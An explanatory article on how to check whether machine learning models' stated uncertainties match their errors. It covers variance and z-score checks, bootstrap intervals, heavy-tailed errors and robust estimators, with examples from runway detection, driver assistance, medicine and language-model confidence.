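# Heavy-tailed errors and the reliability of calibration checks in AI safety evaluations

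## What does it mean to check a model's stated uncertainty?

Many machine learning models report an estimate of how far off each prediction may be. Calibration is the agreement between these stated uncertainties and the model's actual errors. To check calibration, an evaluator runs the model on a test set, a collection of items whose true values are known, and compares the errors with the stated uncertainties. The check matters most when a person or other software acts on the stated uncertainty.

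For example, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find the corners of a runway in a camera image, so that other software can work out the position of a landing aircraft (*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*). The network gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for each corner coordinate. A monitor then finds the aircraft position that best fits the corners and measures how far each corner lies from where that position would put it. It divides each distance by the stated standard deviation, adds up the squares, and rejects all the corners if the total is too large. In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No possible aircraft position fitted all the corners, so the total went over the threshold.

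The monitor divides misfits by the stated standard deviations, so its reliability depends on theirs. If they are too small, harmless misfits produce large totals, and alarms may become so frequent that nobody can use the system. If they are too large, the monitor misses real faults because their totals stay below the threshold. Valentin and colleagues recommend erring towards slightly large uncertainties because they say this keeps the monitor sensitive, but by their own account of the arithmetic, a larger divisor shrinks the total, which would make the monitor less sensitive.

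Road vehicles raise the same issue. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Reddy and Liu, 2026) describes a way to estimate the distance to the car ahead from the size of the characters on its licence plate. The method combines several measurements and gives more weight to those with lower variance, so a bad measurement with too small a variance would distort the distance estimate and the collision warning that depends on it. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical case in which the user is a clinician, who gives a drug if some bodily quantity exceeds a limit. If the clinician believes an interval has a 0.95 probability of containing the true value, but the actual probability is 0.80, the clinician is more confident than the evidence allows.

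A language model often gives an answer along with a probability that the answer is right. Each answer is either right or wrong, so an evaluator compares the stated probabilities with the share of right answers. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, for example, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each and had them rate their certainty from 0 to 100. Stated probabilities can be far from the share of right answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 0.617, but it solved nine, a share of about 0.10. Numerical predictions need a different calculation because their errors vary in size.

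### Two checks from one error model

For a single test item, the error E is the true value minus the predicted value, and the stated uncertainty u is the standard deviation the model gives for that error. (Where the true value comes from a measurement with its own uncertainty, u has to include that as well.) Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, links the two with a simple assumption:

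E = u × D

Here D is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its distribution may have any shape. This assumes only that the errors average zero and that u is their standard deviation.

Two checks follow. Consider all the items with the same u. Their errors have mean 0, so the average of E² among them is simply their variance, u². Now average over the whole test set, with its mixture of small and large uncertainties. The overall variance of the errors is the average of the variances at each level of u, plus a term for any differences between the mean errors at those levels. That last term is zero, because every one of those means is zero. So

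mean E² = mean u²

Evaluators often express the variance comparison as a ratio called the relative calibration error, RCE = (√mean(u²) − √mean(E²)) / √mean(u²), where u is the stated uncertainty and E is the error. The target is 0, and a negative value means that the errors are larger than the stated uncertainties imply.

For the second check, divide before averaging. The z-score of an item is Z = E/u, which under the assumption is just D. It has mean 0 and variance 1, whatever u was, and therefore

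mean Z² = 1

The mean of the squared z-scores is abbreviated ZMS. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) calls it the "SE Var Ratio", where a value of 10 means a squared error ten times the stated variance. A model whose ZMS is well above 1 is overconfident.

Valentin and colleagues found the runway network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing every standard deviation by about 20%. If the true spread were exactly 1.2 times u for every item, the RCE would be −0.2 and the ZMS would be 1.44.

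Both targets hold for averages over unlimited data, so any real test set will miss them by some amount. For the z-scores, 1 is also the wrong target for the many systems that run a handful of models on the same input, report the mean of their predictions, and compute u from the spread. With so few predictions, u is a rough estimate and is sometimes far too small by chance. For normally distributed errors and n predictions, the expected variance of Z is about (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 2 for five predictions and 1.29 for ten. An evaluator who held a group of five models to a target of 1 would wrongly conclude that the group was overconfident.

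### Why the pairing matters

Only one of the two checks depends on which error is paired with which uncertainty. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to five cars, with errors and uncertainties in metres. The last two columns show what happens if items 1 and 5 swap uncertainties.

| Item | E | u | E² | u² | Z² | u after exchange | Z² after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.002 |
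| 2 | −1.4 | 1 | 1.96 | 1 | 1.96 | 1 | 1.96 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 2 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2 | 7.84 | 4 | 1.96 | 2 | 1.96 |
| 5 | −5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Mean | | | 7 | 7 | 1 | | 5.79 |

With the original uncertainties, both checks are exactly on target. After the exchange, the camera states an uncertainty of 5 m for a car it placed almost perfectly and 1 m for the car it misplaced by 5 m, an especially dangerous mistake for a braking system. The RCE, which compares variances, is still 0 because the same five uncertainties still have a mean square of 7. The ZMS rises from 1 to 5.79.

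In *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, Pernot (2023) ran the same experiment on 5,000 synthetic items. With the uncertainties shuffled, the variance of the errors was still 0.98 times the mean squared uncertainty, close enough to 1 to pass. But the variance of the z-scores was 53.8, when it should have been 1.

### Average and conditional calibration

So far both checks run over the whole test set, so they test average calibration, and errors of opposite kinds can cancel. If the ZMS is 0.5 in one half of the test set and 1.5 in the other, the ZMS for the whole set is a perfect 1, though the model overstates its uncertainty in the first half and understates it in the second. For another synthetic dataset, Pernot took well-calibrated data in which some items were much harder than others and replaced the stated uncertainties with small random variations around one common value.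 The new uncertainties carried no information about which items were hard, but they passed both checks, with ratios of 0.97 and 1.02.

Conditional calibration is the stricter requirement that the agreement hold within groups of items. Items can be grouped by stated uncertainty or by some feature of the input, and success with one grouping does not guarantee success with the other. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a model that predicts the energy needed to break molecules into atoms. Over 13,885 molecules the ZMS was 0.96, which he judged satisfactory. But sorting the same molecules by mass showed that the stated uncertainties were probably too large for the lighter molecules and slightly too small for those heavier than the main cluster.

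Medical systems show why calibration matters to users. *Aletheia* (2026), which describes a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, reports that calibration is worst for critical conditions. Boie and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, a difference that a single figure for all specialties would have hidden.

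Someone who acts on a single prediction wants to know whether its stated uncertainty is right. No test can establish this, because each item gives only one error. The closest substitute is to test groups of predictions. Some statistics include this grouping in their definition, such as the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which averages the absolute value of the RCE over groups with similar stated uncertainty.

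Average calibration is still worth testing separately. If the ZMS is 1 in every group, it must be 1 overall, so a model that fails on average must also fail in at least one group. The whole test set also has more items than any group in it, so testing it can detect smaller faults.

### Calibration does not require normal errors

The error model implies that the z-scores should have mean 0 and variance 1, but not that they should follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If each of a model's errors is either +u or −u, with equal chances, the errors are far from normally distributed, yet Z² is 1 for every item and the calibration is perfect. A more realistic case comes from Pernot's synthetic data, where he drew errors from a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles the normal but produces extreme values more often, especially when it has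 few degrees of freedom (ν). The variance of the z-scores was 0.96, and the dataset passed.

Confusing calibration with normality has practical consequences. In 2024, Pernot examined 33 datasets of materials properties whose publishers had tied calibration to normal z-scores, and observed that very few would count as calibrated by that standard. The shape of the z-score distribution does matter for other purposes. The runway monitor takes its alarm threshold from the normal distribution, so a network could have a ZMS of exactly 1 and still set off more false alarms than its designers planned.

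### From a number to a pass or a fail

A ZMS of 1.08 might reflect a slightly overconfident model or chance in the selection of test items. To judge which is more plausible, Pernot uses a bootstrap interval. The computer draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, at random and with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. Each error stays paired with its own uncertainty. The computer calculates the ZMS of the new set, repeats this thousands of times (10,000 in the 2024 study), and uses the spread of results to derive a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The model passes if the target lies inside the range. The RCE is checked the same way, with a target of 0.

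For the molecular energies, the 2024 study gives a ZMS of 0.97, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.01. This pass is informative because the interval is narrow enough to exclude any large miscalibration on average.

A pass with a wide interval is much weaker evidence of calibration. After the exchange, the five cars have a ZMS of 5.79. About a third of all resamples leave out item 5, and about one in six resamples has a ZMS below 1. An interval that cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the resampled values therefore includes 1, and the camera passes. The same thing happens with datasets of realistic size. Among the 33 materials datasets, Pernot found one with a huge ZMS that passed because its interval was so wide.

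The opposite mistake occurs too. In Pernot's simulations, some intervals were too narrow, and data he had constructed to be calibrated failed more often than the nominal 5% of the time. In the earlier work he advised using at least 100 items, which keeps the real success rate of a nominal 95% interval at 90% or better. Reaching 95% with z-scores from a Student's t distribution took 1,000 items.

These cases all have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are common enough for a few of them to dominate an average. Adult height doesn't have a heavy tail, so adding the tallest person in the country to a group of a thousand barely changes the average. Home insurance claims are heavy-tailed because most are for a leak or a broken window, but a single house fire can cost the insurer more than all the other claims from that street in a decade. An estimate of the average claim based on a year without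 a fire would be far too low, and nothing in that year's data would show the error.

Both calibration checks average squared values, so a few large values can dominate the result. In the table above, item 5 alone contributes 25 of the 35 units in the sum of squared errors. Pernot found heavy tails in many of the machine learning datasets he examined, and the variance comparison and the ZMS often gave opposite results on the same data, even though they follow from the same assumption. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) compared the common calibration measures for numerical predictions on 26 datasets and also found frequent conflicts, enough for a developer to pick whichever measure makes the model look best. An evaluator who has only one result therefore needs to know when a pass or a fail can be trusted.

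## Why do heavy tails make averages of squared errors unreliable?

The mean squared error of a test set usually differs from its true value, which is the average over unlimited data. The likely size of the difference depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The same argument applies to z-scores, with Z in place of E.

### Tail exponents and moments

When errors are normally distributed, large ones become rare very quickly. About one in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from zero, and about one in 16,000 lies more than four. Under a Student's t distribution, large errors become rare much more slowly. Far from zero, the probability of an error larger than x is roughly proportional to 1/x^ν, where ν is called the tail exponent. Each doubling of x therefore divides the probability by about 2^ν, which is 8 when ν = 3.

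The tail exponent ν determines for which powers k the average of |E|^k is finite. We can split the tail into bands of errors from 10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80, and so on. Errors double from one band to the next, so |E|^k grows by a factor of 2^k, while the number of items shrinks by a factor of 2^ν. If k is smaller than ν, each band adds less than the one before and the total is finite. If k equals ν, every band adds the same amount and the total is infinite.

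The variance of E is the average of E², which is finite only for ν above 2. The variance of E² depends on the average of E⁴, which is finite only for ν above 4. With ν between 2 and 4, the true mean squared error is finite, but squared errors have infinite variance around it.

Real data can have tails this heavy. Pernot fitted t-shaped distributions to the errors in nine published datasets of physical and chemical properties. The fitted ν was below 4 in six of them, and below 2 in two of those six. Such a fit extrapolates beyond the largest recorded error, so it cannot prove that a variance is infinite. But much larger samples show the same pattern. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (Taddy, Lopes and Gardner, 2016) examines weekly spending in groups of 1 to 30 million eBay users. In a typical group, fewer than 0.05% of users spent over $2,000,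 but they accounted for 20% of the spending. The fitted tail had infinite variance for two-thirds of the groups.

### The standard error of a mean square

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of a single value divided by √n, where n is the number of values. Here the values are squared errors. Suppose the errors have mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of E² is then the average of E⁴ minus 1, and for such errors the average of E⁴ is the kurtosis, a standard measure of tail weight. So

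standard error of mean E² = √((kurtosis − 1)/n)

The kurtosis is 3 for normal errors and 3 + 6/(ν − 4) for t errors with ν above 4. For a test set of 5,000 items this gives:

| Errors, scaled to variance 1 | Kurtosis | Standard error of mean E² | Share of the true mean E² from the largest 1 in 5,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| Student's t, ν = 5 | 9 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Student's t, ν = 4 | infinite | infinite | 3% |
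| Student's t, ν = 3 | infinite | infinite | 10% |

With ν = 5, then, 5,000 items are only as informative as 1,250 items with normal errors.

As long as ν is above 2, the average still approaches the true value as the test set grows, even if its standard error is infinite, but it does so slowly. Halving the typical error normally takes four times as many items, but it takes about eight times as many for ν = 3 and 32 times as many for ν = 2.5. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, proved that no interval can shrink in proportion to 1/√n across distributions with infinite variance, so a better method would not restore the usual rate.

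### Why a typical test set gives too low a figure

Suppose that of every 10,000 items, 9,999 have a squared error of 0.5 and one has a squared error of 5,000. The true mean is about 1, and the rare large errors supply half of it.

A test set of 5,000 items has a 61% chance of containing no rare item, in which case its mean squared error is 0.5, half the true value. With one rare item the mean is 1.5, and with two it is 2.5. These results average out to 1 over many test sets, but each one misses the true value by at least 0.5, and most are too low. An evaluator can't detect a low result from the estimated standard error, because that is also too low when the rare items are missing.

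Student's t errors cause the same problem to a lesser degree. In the last row of the table, one item in 5,000 accounts for 10% of the true mean square, and 37% of test sets of 5,000 items contain no such item.

Lopsided squared errors also increase the number of items an ordinary confidence interval needs. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) cites a rule that Boos and Hughes-Oliver derived from simulations. Under this rule, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean at least 94% of the time if the number of items is at least (5.66 × skewness)², where skewness measures how lopsided the values are. That is about 260 items for squared normal errors, 1,100 for squared t errors at ν = 10, and 6,300 at ν = 7. At ν = 6 the skewness becomes infinite, so no number of items satisfies the rule. The rule concerns intervals based on the normal approximation, but Pernot's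 simulated bootstrap intervals also began to fail at about ν = 6, where the variance of the squared errors is still finite.

### Why resampling does not help

A bootstrap resample cannot contain an error larger than the largest one in the test set. In the two-value example, if the test set has no rare item, every resample has a mean of 0.5, so the interval contains only 0.5, which is not the true value. If the test set has one rare item, resamples contain it zero to several times, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5. Across all test sets, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 39% of the time.

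A million items would largely fix the problem in this example, because about a hundred of them would be rare ones. But when the variance is infinite, more data may never help. In *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, Athreya (1987) studied distributions whose rescaled averages converge to a stable law, a heavy-tailed limit that replaces the normal curve. He proved that the bootstrap version of the average does not converge to that limit, because the bootstrap distribution still depends on which sample the analyst drew, however large the sample is. This result applies to squared errors when the errors follow a t distribution with ν between 2 and 4.

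The largest few values cause the problem. *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Hall, 1990) showed that they determine the bootstrap distribution when the variance is infinite. In that case, the largest value stays comparable in size to the whole error of the sum as the sample grows. About 37% of resamples omit it, 37% include it once and 18% include it twice, so the resampled averages cluster around values that depend on that one item. Another test set has a different largest item and gives different clusters.

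Statisticians have proposed fixes, such as drawing resamples much smaller than the original sample. These work in theory, but *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions* (Cornea and Davidson, 2012) found them quite unreliable except in very large samples. The paper's own method estimates the tail exponent and simulates new data from a stable law, so the simulated values can be larger than any in the sample. It did well in the paper's simulations unless the tail exponent was close to 1 and the distribution was heavily skewed. Squared errors have only one long tail and a tail exponent of ν/2, so they fall under this exception when ν is just above 2.

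### No interval works for every distribution

No other method gives a finite interval for the mean that is always valid, however wide. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) shows that for any method that computes a finite interval from a sample, there are distributions with finite variance for which the interval contains the true mean as rarely as one likes.

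Suppose a tiny fraction of any distribution P, say one item in ten million, is replaced with a single far-off value. In 99.95% of samples of 5,000 items, that value does not appear and the data look exactly like data from P. But a value ten million units away moves the mean by about one unit, and a more distant value can move it any distance. Because the two distributions almost always produce the same data, a method that works for every distribution must give intervals that include the new mean nearly as often as the old one. The new mean could be anywhere, so the interval would have to be infinitely long.

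Squared errors cannot be negative, so an unseen extreme value can raise their mean a great deal but can hardly lower it. A lower confidence limit for the mean can therefore be reliable even when an upper limit cannot. Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation*, gives a lower limit that holds for any non-negative distribution and any sample size, and explains why no such upper limit exists. Gat's limit is moderately looser than the standard one. For counts of violent deaths in 47 groups of Iraqi households, with an average of 6.4, the standard method gave a lower limit of 4.0, and Gat's gave 2.3 or 2.8, depending on the version. Mineiro (2022), in *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean*, provides lower limits that remain valid while the data are still coming in.

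A calibration check can therefore show, at the chosen confidence level, that a model is overconfident if a guaranteed lower limit for the ZMS is above 1. But without further assumptions, no test set can give the same guarantee that a model is not overconfident, which is what evaluators of safety-critical systems usually want to establish.

A known limit on the size of the errors would be enough. If a camera reports distances between 0 and 200 m and all the cars are within that range, its error cannot exceed 200 m. Owen mentions Hoeffding's inequality, which gives guaranteed intervals for values with known limits. But these intervals can be very wide. Suppose the true mean squared error is 1 and no error can exceed 10. With 5,000 items, the interval extends about 1.9 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to detect a model whose mean squared error is twice what it should be.

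### Median-of-means

Much recent work replaces the plain average with an estimator that a few extreme values cannot move far. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, describe the simplest, median-of-means. The evaluator splits the items at random into k blocks of equal size, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. For 95% confidence, their formula k = 8 log(1/0.05) gives 24 blocks, so a test set of 5,000 items has 208 items per block, with 8 left over.

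Each block average has at least a 75% chance of lying within two of its standard errors of the true mean. One enormous error distorts only the average of the block that contains it, and the median of the block averages can miss by more than two standard errors only if at least half of the block averages do. With k blocks, the probability of that is at most e^(−k/8), or about 5% for 24 blocks.

For any distribution with finite variance, the median-of-means estimate is within σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where σ is the standard deviation of the values and δ is the failure rate the evaluator will accept. The comparable bound for the plain average is σ/√(nδ), which Lugosi and Mendelson describe as essentially the best possible without stronger assumptions. With n = 5,000 items and δ = 0.05, the plain average has the better bound, 0.06σ against 0.14σ. Median-of-means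 has the better bound when the evaluator wants near certainty. At δ = 0.001, its bound is 0.21σ and that of the plain average is 0.45σ.

These bounds are in units of σ, the standard deviation of the squared errors, which heavy tails can make very large. In the two-value example, σ is about 50, so the 95% bound for median-of-means is about 7, while the true value being estimated is 1. The estimate is 0.5 in practically every test set, because a rare item affects only one block and doesn't change the median. The plain average is too low in 61% of test sets, and median-of-means is too low in almost all of them. Median-of-means protects against occasional large overestimates, but it also suppresses the large values that reveal a model's overconfidence.

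Median-of-means also gives no interval that the evaluator can compute, because σ is unknown. Estimating σ means averaging fourth powers of the errors, which is harder than the original problem. Devroye and colleagues showed that extra assumptions can solve this. One is a limit on the kurtosis of the values, but for squared errors that involves eighth powers of E and requires ν above 8. Another is rough symmetry, meaning that averages of moderately many items fall on each side of the true mean at least a third of the time. The blocks in the two-value example don't meet this condition, because 98% of them have averages below the true mean.

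### The effective sample size

Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, worked out how much an analyst has to assume to get a valid interval. Let ξ be a value's distance from the true mean in standard deviations, so that ξ² averages 1. For a sample of n items and a given γ, the reduced average of ξ² counts any value of ξ² above nγ/log(1/δ) as zero. They define α, a number between 0 and 1, as the largest γ for which this reduced average is at least γ. It is roughly the share of the variance that comes from values moderate enough to show up reliably in the sample. The effective sample size is n × α.

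For the squares of 5,000 normal errors, α is almost 1, so the effective sample size is close to 5,000. For squared t errors with ν = 5, α is about two-thirds, and the effective sample size is about 3,400. In the two-value example, α is 0.0001, so the effective sample size of the 5,000 items is 0.5.

Hammouda and colleagues describe distributions with a small α as having a "variance gap", meaning that very rare values account for most of the variance and moderate ones for little. They illustrate the danger with two distributions that almost always produce identical samples. Both give the value −1 in all but one draw in a million. In one distribution, the rare value is 999,999, which makes the mean 0. In the other, it is either 999 or −1,001 with equal probability, which makes the mean −1. Under either distribution, 99.5% of samples of 5,000 consist entirely of −1, and such a sample gives almost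 no evidence about which mean is right.

Their main theorem shows that if the analyst knows that α is at least some value a, and n × a is large enough, there is an interval that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Its length is at most a constant times σ√(log(1/δ)/(n × a)), so lowering a from 1 to 0.25 doubles this limit. The theorem also shows that the analyst cannot learn a from the data. An interval that is valid for all distributions with α of at least a must have a length of this order even when the actual distribution is much easier. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) contains a similar result for incomplete data. If an interval is valid for every distribution with a given maximum variance, its length has nearly the same order when the tails are light as when they are heavy.

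The proof of the negative part uses two mixtures that share a main component and differ in a rare one. For 200 items, δ = 0.05 and a = 0.1, the main component is a normal distribution with mean 0.39 and variance 1, and it supplies 98.5% of the values. In one mixture the remaining 1.5% are at about −25, which brings the overall mean to 0. In the other they are at 0, and the overall mean is 0.38. A sample contains three rare values on average, but about 5% of samples contain none, and in those samples the two mixtures are indistinguishable. A 95% interval may miss the true mean in only 5% of samples, so even in these samples it has to be long enough to include both means.

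Hammouda and colleagues construct their interval using median-of-means estimates of both the mean and the variance. The variance estimate may be as low as α/4 times the true variance, so they widen the interval by 1/√a. The value of a has to come from outside the test set, for example from physical knowledge or a larger set of similar data. Taddy and colleagues similarly estimated the tail exponent from 100,000 high-spending eBay users and applied it to smaller groups.

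In simulations, Hammouda and colleagues compared their interval with that of Devroye and colleagues and with the textbook interval based on Student's t. They drew data from lopsided mixtures with α set to 1, 0.25 and 0.1. At α = 1, both robust intervals reached the nominal success rate and had similar lengths. As α fell, the interval of Devroye and colleagues failed much more often than it should, and the textbook interval also fell short. The new interval kept its success rate but was wider. Because the mixtures came from the theory, the experiment shows that the predicted failure occurs but not how common it is in practice. Hammouda and colleagues also assumed a = 0.25 throughout, which was false at α = 0.1, so the new interval's success there reflects cautious constants rather than the theorem.

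### Deleting outliers changes the question

If an evaluator deletes the one error that dominates the average, the remaining data vary much less and the intervals become narrow. But they are then intervals for the mean squared error of only the items that are not extreme.

Deleting the largest 1% of errors removes about 8% of the true mean square if the errors are normal, but about 36% if they follow a t distribution with ν = 3. If a model with such t errors states the same uncertainty for every item, deleting the largest 1% will make it look calibrated when its stated uncertainty is about a fifth too small. A model with the correct uncertainty will look too cautious, and recalibrating it on the trimmed data would make it overconfident.

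Capping the extreme values instead of deleting them causes the same problem. Taddy and colleagues call this a common stopgap in online experiments and note that the result is very sensitive to the cap. The ordinary bootstrap is no help in choosing the cap, because it also fails on heavy-tailed data.

Hammouda and colleagues point out that values that look like outliers may be rare members of the population under study. In satellite positioning, for example, an occasional loss of signal causes very large errors. The runway network's 184 m error is a similar case. Removing that image would give a steadier estimate of the network's ordinary accuracy, but the monitor is meant to catch failures of that size. Deleting an item is justified when it does not belong in the test set, for instance because someone recorded its true value wrongly. A large error is a reason to check for such a mistake,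 but is not itself evidence of one.

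## Why are z-score checks steadier than comparisons of variances?

Suppose a camera estimates the distance to 1,000 cars. For 999 of them it reports an uncertainty u of 1 m, and their mean squared error is 1 m², as it should be. The last car is in thick fog, and the camera reports an uncertainty of 100 m. The first two rows of the table show both checks for two possible errors on that car. The third row replaces it with a car for which the camera reports an uncertainty of 1 cm but makes an error of 1 m.

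| u for the last car | E | Z | RCE (target 0) | ZMS (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | −0.93 | 1.003 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | −0.0005 | 11.0 |

Errors of 10 m and 200 m are both unremarkable for a standard deviation of 100 m. If the error is normally distributed, it is below 10 m about 8% of the time and above 200 m about 5% of the time. But an RCE of 0.68 would usually mean that the stated uncertainties are about three times too large, and an RCE of −0.93 that they are about half as large as they should be. With a normal error on the foggy car, the RCE comes within 0.1 of its target in only about 11% of test sets, although the camera is perfectly calibrated, whereas the ZMS barely changes.

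A bootstrap interval does not make the RCE a reliable check. Many resamples leave out the foggy car, so the interval includes 0 for either error, and passing the check means little.

### Same z-scores, different weights

Since E = u × Z, each squared error is u²Z². Dividing the mean squared error by the mean squared uncertainty therefore gives

mean E² / mean u² = sum of u²Z² / sum of u²

The quantity (1 − RCE)² is a weighted average of the squared z-scores, with weights proportional to u². The ZMS is their unweighted average. In the example, the foggy car has 91% of the weight in the variance comparison and 0.1% in the ZMS. The weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over (sum of u²)² / (sum of u⁴) items, which is 1.2 of the 1,000 items in the example.

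If the z-scores are independent and their squares all have the same finite variance, an equally weighted average of the squares is less noisy than any other weighted average. The ZMS weights the squares equally, so it is steadier than the variance comparison whenever the stated uncertainties differ. This advantage can disappear if the distribution of z-scores varies across items, for example if the items with the smallest uncertainties have the most variable z-scores.

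Equal weights also make the ZMS less sensitive to a few greatly overstated uncertainties. Suppose the camera's stated uncertainty is 100 m for ten of the 1,000 cars, but its errors on them are about 1 m, like those on the other cars. The ZMS is 0.99, which passes, because one item with an overstated uncertainty can lower it by no more than 1/1,000. The RCE is 0.90, which clearly fails. Overstated uncertainties are usually less dangerous than understated ones, but they can still hide a fault from a system like the runway monitor.

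### When the ZMS jumps

In the third row of the table, one car raises the ZMS to 11, which is misleading as a description of the whole test set. An evaluator who relied on this value to correct the uncertainties would multiply them all by √11, or about 3.3, making 999 good ones too large.

It is, however, a correct warning about the one car. A normal error practically never lies as far as 100 standard deviations from zero. Even an error from a Student's t distribution with ν = 3, scaled to have the stated standard deviation, does so only about once in 2.4 million items. Either the camera's stated standard deviation was far too small or something is wrong with the data, such as an incorrect true distance.

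The error is no larger than the camera's other errors, but it is dangerous because the stated uncertainty is only 1 cm. Software that weights measurements by the inverse of their variance, as the licence-plate method does, would give this one 10,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The variance comparison barely detects this kind of fault. If 100 of the 1,000 cars had an uncertainty of 1 cm and an error of 1 m, the RCE would still be only −0.05.

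The formal ZMS test can also miss this problem. The camera passes because, as in the earlier example with five cars, enough resamples omit the worst item, and the interval runs from about 1 to about 31. In the materials dataset, Pernot found a ZMS of 820 that still passed, and five outlying errors caused it. An evaluator should therefore look at the largest z-scores individually as well as the test result.

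Very small uncertainties can also be an artefact. Pernot found some that were zero or negative, and thinks they most likely came from a recalibration formula with no lower limit. For right-or-wrong answers with stated probabilities near 0 or 1, small values of u are routine, which reverses the ZMS's advantage.

### Heavy-tailed errors with normal z-scores

In the camera example, a single item made the uncertainties heavy-tailed. Pernot uses a standard model in which the heavy tail comes from how uncertainty varies across the whole test set. The model keeps the assumption E = u × D and gives D a standard normal distribution. The squared uncertainties follow an inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters equal to ν/2, a common choice for modelling variances.

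For a whole number ν, this means that 1/u² behaves like the average of ν squared standard normal numbers. Calling that average A, we have u = 1/√A, and so

E = D / √A

This is the standard definition of a Student's t variable with ν degrees of freedom. Each error is normal given its uncertainty, but the pooled errors have a heavy tail because most of the large errors come from items with large uncertainties. Dividing each error by its uncertainty gives D, so the z-scores are exactly normal for every value of ν.

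The mean squared error and the mean squared uncertainty both equal ν/(ν − 2), which is 3 for ν = 3, 21 for ν = 2.1 and infinite at ν = 2. The true ZMS stays at 1 as ν falls, and the standard error of its estimate from 5,000 items stays at 0.02.

In this model, items with an error of size x have an average squared z-score of (ν + 1)x² / (ν + x²), which is always below ν + 1. With ν = 3, an error of 100 adds 10,000 to the sum of squared errors but on average slightly less than 4 to the sum of squared z-scores. The second figure is small because the stated uncertainty is nearly always large when such an error occurs.

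The weights imply that, for ν above 4 and a large test set, the variance comparison is about as noisy as a ZMS computed from a fraction (ν − 4)/(ν − 2) of the items. That fraction is three-quarters for ν = 10, half for ν = 6 and a third for ν = 5. When ν is 4 or less, u² has infinite variance, and the fraction shrinks towards zero as the test set grows.

Real models do not follow this pattern exactly. Pernot fitted it to nine datasets of physical and chemical properties. The tails of the errors never matched those predicted from the tails of the uncertainties, so either the z-scores were not normal or the models were not properly calibrated.

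### Simulated pass rates

To measure how often a calibrated model passes each check, Pernot created 1,000 calibrated datasets of 5,000 items for each setting and computed a 95% bootstrap interval for each dataset.

One set of simulations used the model above, with normal z-scores and ν from 2 to 10. The ZMS test passed about 95% of the datasets at every value of ν. The RCE test's pass rate on the same datasets dropped sharply below ν = 4 and was under 80% at ν = 2, a limiting case where the true mean squared uncertainty is infinite.

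In another set, Pernot kept the distribution of the uncertainties fixed at ν = 6 and made the z-scores heavy-tailed by drawing D from a Student's t distribution, rescaled to have variance 1 so that the data remained calibrated. Both tests became unreliable when D had fewer than about six degrees of freedom. At 2.1, the lowest value he tried, each test passed only about 65% of the datasets, so about a third of perfectly calibrated models would have failed. Dividing by u cannot help here because the heavy tail is in D, which remains after the division.

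The advantage of the ZMS therefore depends on how well the model's uncertainties track the difficulty of the items. If the items vary greatly in difficulty but a model assigns the same uncertainty to all of them, its z-scores are its errors divided by a constant and have the same tails. The weights in the variance comparison are also equal, so (1 − RCE)² equals the ZMS and the two checks are the same.

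Pernot proposes a screen for datasets on which the checks may be unreliable. The evaluator subtracts the median of the squared values from their mean, then divides by their average distance from the median. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is about 0.64 for squares of normal values. Based on his simulations, Pernot suggests distrusting the RCE if the result for u² exceeds 0.6, and both checks if the result for E² or Z² exceeds 0.8. He describes these limits as indicative because they depend on the distributions he simulated.

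The screen works on the camera example. The figure for u² is about 1.0 with the foggy car, and the figure for Z² is about 0.97 with the overconfident estimate if the other errors are normally distributed. But neither the screen nor the bootstrap can detect rare extreme values that are missing from the test set.

### The bias from the square roots

The RCE has another weakness, which comes from the square root in its formula. For a calibrated model and a given set of uncertainties, the mean squared error is correct on average over many test sets, but its square root is slightly too low on average. Suppose the correct value is 1 and the mean squared error comes out as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The square roots are 0.71 and 1.22, which average 0.97, so the RCE is about 0.03 on average instead of 0.

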